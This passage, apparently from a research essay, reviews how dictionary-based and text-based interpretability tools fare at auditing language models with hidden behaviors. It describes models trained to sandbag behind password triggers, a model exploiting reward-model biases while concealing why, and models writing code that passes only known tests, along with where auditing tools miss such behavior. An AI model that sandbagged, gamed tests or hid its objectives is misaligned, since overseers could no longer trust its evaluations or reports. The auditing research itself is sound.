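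The dictionary tool probably missed this behavior at the first step, because its prompts are questions about the model and not messages from Anthropic staff. The activation oracle and the logit lens, which turns activations into next-word predictions, support this explanation because they read the same 50 prompts and also failed, even though they don't use a dictionary. Steering tools work on any prompt the agent writes, and they failed too, so the agent presumably seldom tried the right kind of user. Nobody has reported running the dictionary on a prompt from an Anthropic researcher, which would show whether the dictionary has a relevant latent.

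A third group of models, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that works only for the known test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The tool did return relevant latents for these models, including one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

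Sheshadri and colleagues treat this as the agent's failure to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. That is fair, but the evidence was weak because the label identifies only the setting, not what the model does there, which could be cheating, sabotage or nothing unusual. A more capable auditor might have given the model an unsolvable problem and read the code carefully.

### Separating the tool's failures from the agent's

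There is good evidence that the agent failed to make good use of some of its tools. When it wrote its own openings for plain-text continuation, its success rate was about the same as with chat alone, and in two thirds of these runs it never used the tool. With the same technique, the success rate was 58.0 percent when a second model wrote the openings. An agent's failure with a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary lacked the right latent.

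Sheshadri and colleagues measured the tools without the agent by giving a classifier a description of the hidden behavior and having it judge each tool's output. For the dictionary, they used a single prompt, "What is your goal?", and had the classifier judge the labels at each token position separately. They counted a model as a success if at least 10 percent of the outputs were strong evidence of the hidden behavior.

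This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool produces plenty of useful evidence, but it gives too little credit for rare features. If 30 positions survive the filters and only one contains a decisive latent, the model counts as a failure. A better test for rare features would use prompts known to trigger the behavior and count the relevant latents before filtering and after each filter. This could show whether the dictionary had any and which filters removed them.

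### Models that hid their abilities

Human auditors can also struggle, even when the test prompts trigger the behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, or conceal their abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the five models sandbagged, both built from Llama 3.3 70B. One, called Cedar, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a string of special tokens came before the system message. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and indenting the tool descriptions by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked its full ability. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

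The blue team spent 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer greatly improved its performance, which showed the team that Cedar had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

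No one used sparse autoencoders in the game, because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Ready-made ones exist for some models, but choosing one would have been hard because the rules barred the blue team from working out which original models the five in the game came from.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, both on the evaluation tasks, where the models were sandbagging, and on ordinary chat for comparison. Some of the most active latents concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. These were more common in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, whose top latents more often concerned the task, such as latents for step-by-step reasoning.

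One latent, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", followed the expected pattern more closely. Its activity rose more from chat to evaluations in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But its activity in Cedar was unusually low in chat, and the difference appears only after correcting for that. The latent's strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed.

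An auditor reading a list of the strongest latents would not have seen this one. AuditBench's first filter would probably have removed it too, because the latent's label describes an assistant explaining its limitations. The blue team had no access to the original Llama or the password, so it could not have made the comparison that revealed the latent.

The dictionary could also have misled the team. In the original Llama, the most active latent on the evaluations had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. In ordinary chat, that latent was not among the 20 most active. An auditor who saw this in an unknown model could easily have concluded that the model was sandbagging.

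Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether a dictionary would have helped. They did not steer or delete any of the latents, so it is unclear whether the sandbagging depends on those latents.

Cedar's activations contained a usable signal. Linear probes trained on honest and dishonest statements scored higher on Cedar than on a weaker reference model or on Cedar with the password. The blue team had these probes during the game but didn't trust them enough to act on them, partly because double negatives triggered them in other models. Similar probes failed on Oak. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate a weaker one may create a reflex without any representation of underperforming on purpose. In that case, there might be no sandbagging feature for a dictionary to learn.

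### One hidden objective and two dictionaries

In another auditing game in 2025, three of the four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes its training. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide the reason. An auditor succeeds by finding the common cause of these habits.

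Automated agents that repeated this audit provide the clearest evidence of what a dictionary contributes to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. The audited model was the same in both cases, so the concept was there to find. This is strong evidence that the choice of the dictionary's training corpus can hide a safety-relevant concept from an auditor.

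The success required the incriminating documents, which makes it less encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a dictionary may act as a complicated way of searching its own training data, which an auditor who has the data can search directly. In their experiments, agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

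They then trained a new dictionary on generic text and gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dictionary did not reliably improve the agent's success, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. It had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, reward-model bias.

This fits the frequency pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet. Chocolate recipes are common in generic text, whereas discussion of biased reward models is rare.

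### Describing activations without a dictionary

Some newer tools avoid a fixed list of latents by training a language model to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a model to answer questions about another copy's activations. The auditor records an activation vector $v$ from the target model and gives the oracle a prompt containing a placeholder token and a question. Near the start of the oracle's processing, the method adds $v$ to the activation $h$ at the placeholder:

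$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so the oracle's input doesn't include the original length of $v$. Token normalization discards the same information before dictionary training.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about a chatbot's instructions, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest involve predicting the words just before or after the recorded tokens. None of the training activations come from fine-tuned models, but the oracles can still reveal what fine-tuning added. On models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, an oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability tool.

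A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize

$$\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The text takes the place of the latents in a sparse autoencoder. To keep it readable, they first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

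Agents with this tool could find the cause of the hidden objective without access to the model's training data. The tool's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text did not include the documents about it. The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on those documents. An outside auditor would therefore need the model's weights as well as its activations.

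Both methods still involve choices that can hide a behavior:

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 25, 50 and 75 percent depth in training, 50 percent in the audits | Just before the middle for the hidden objective, two thirds deep in other tests |
| Training text | Chatbot instructions, classification tasks, pretraining and chat text | About 95 percent similar to pretraining text, the rest from earlier Claude models |
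| Left to the auditor | Which tokens to read and what to ask | Which tokens to read |

In the hidden-objective audit, the results depended heavily on which layer the autoencoders were trained on. Those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model revealed specific biases but never the reward model, which was much the same gap the generic dictionary had. Only those trained on a layer just before the middle revealed the biases' common cause. An auditor facing an unknown behavior would have to try several layers, each requiring its own expensive training run.

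Natural language autoencoders are trained on reconstruction error, which, as with dictionaries, gives little reward for capturing weak or rare features. The ones Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance, and nobody has measured whether their explanations omit rare features.

Auditors also have to choose which tokens to explain, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, using explanations for 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a blackmail scenario, this suspicion appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's own written reasoning. The passages that mentioned it were short, so random sampling mostly missed them, and even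 explanations for neighboring tokens did not mention it.

Unlike a latent's activation, an explanation in words can also make false claims about the text. The verbalizer might correctly describe a text as Korean history and then invent a king who never appears in it. Claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true, which helps the auditor judge persistent themes. But a sign of deception that appears on only one token would be hard to distinguish from an invention.

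Activation oracles have a related problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, so the auditor learns only what they could have read in the transcript. The paper recommends giving the oracle activations from several layers and token positions, and training it on text that the target model wrote.

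*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviors of language models and tested how edits to the prompt changed them. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The hidden-objective audit is a better case for such tools, because the invented study was in the model's weights and would not appear in an ordinary conversation about recipes.
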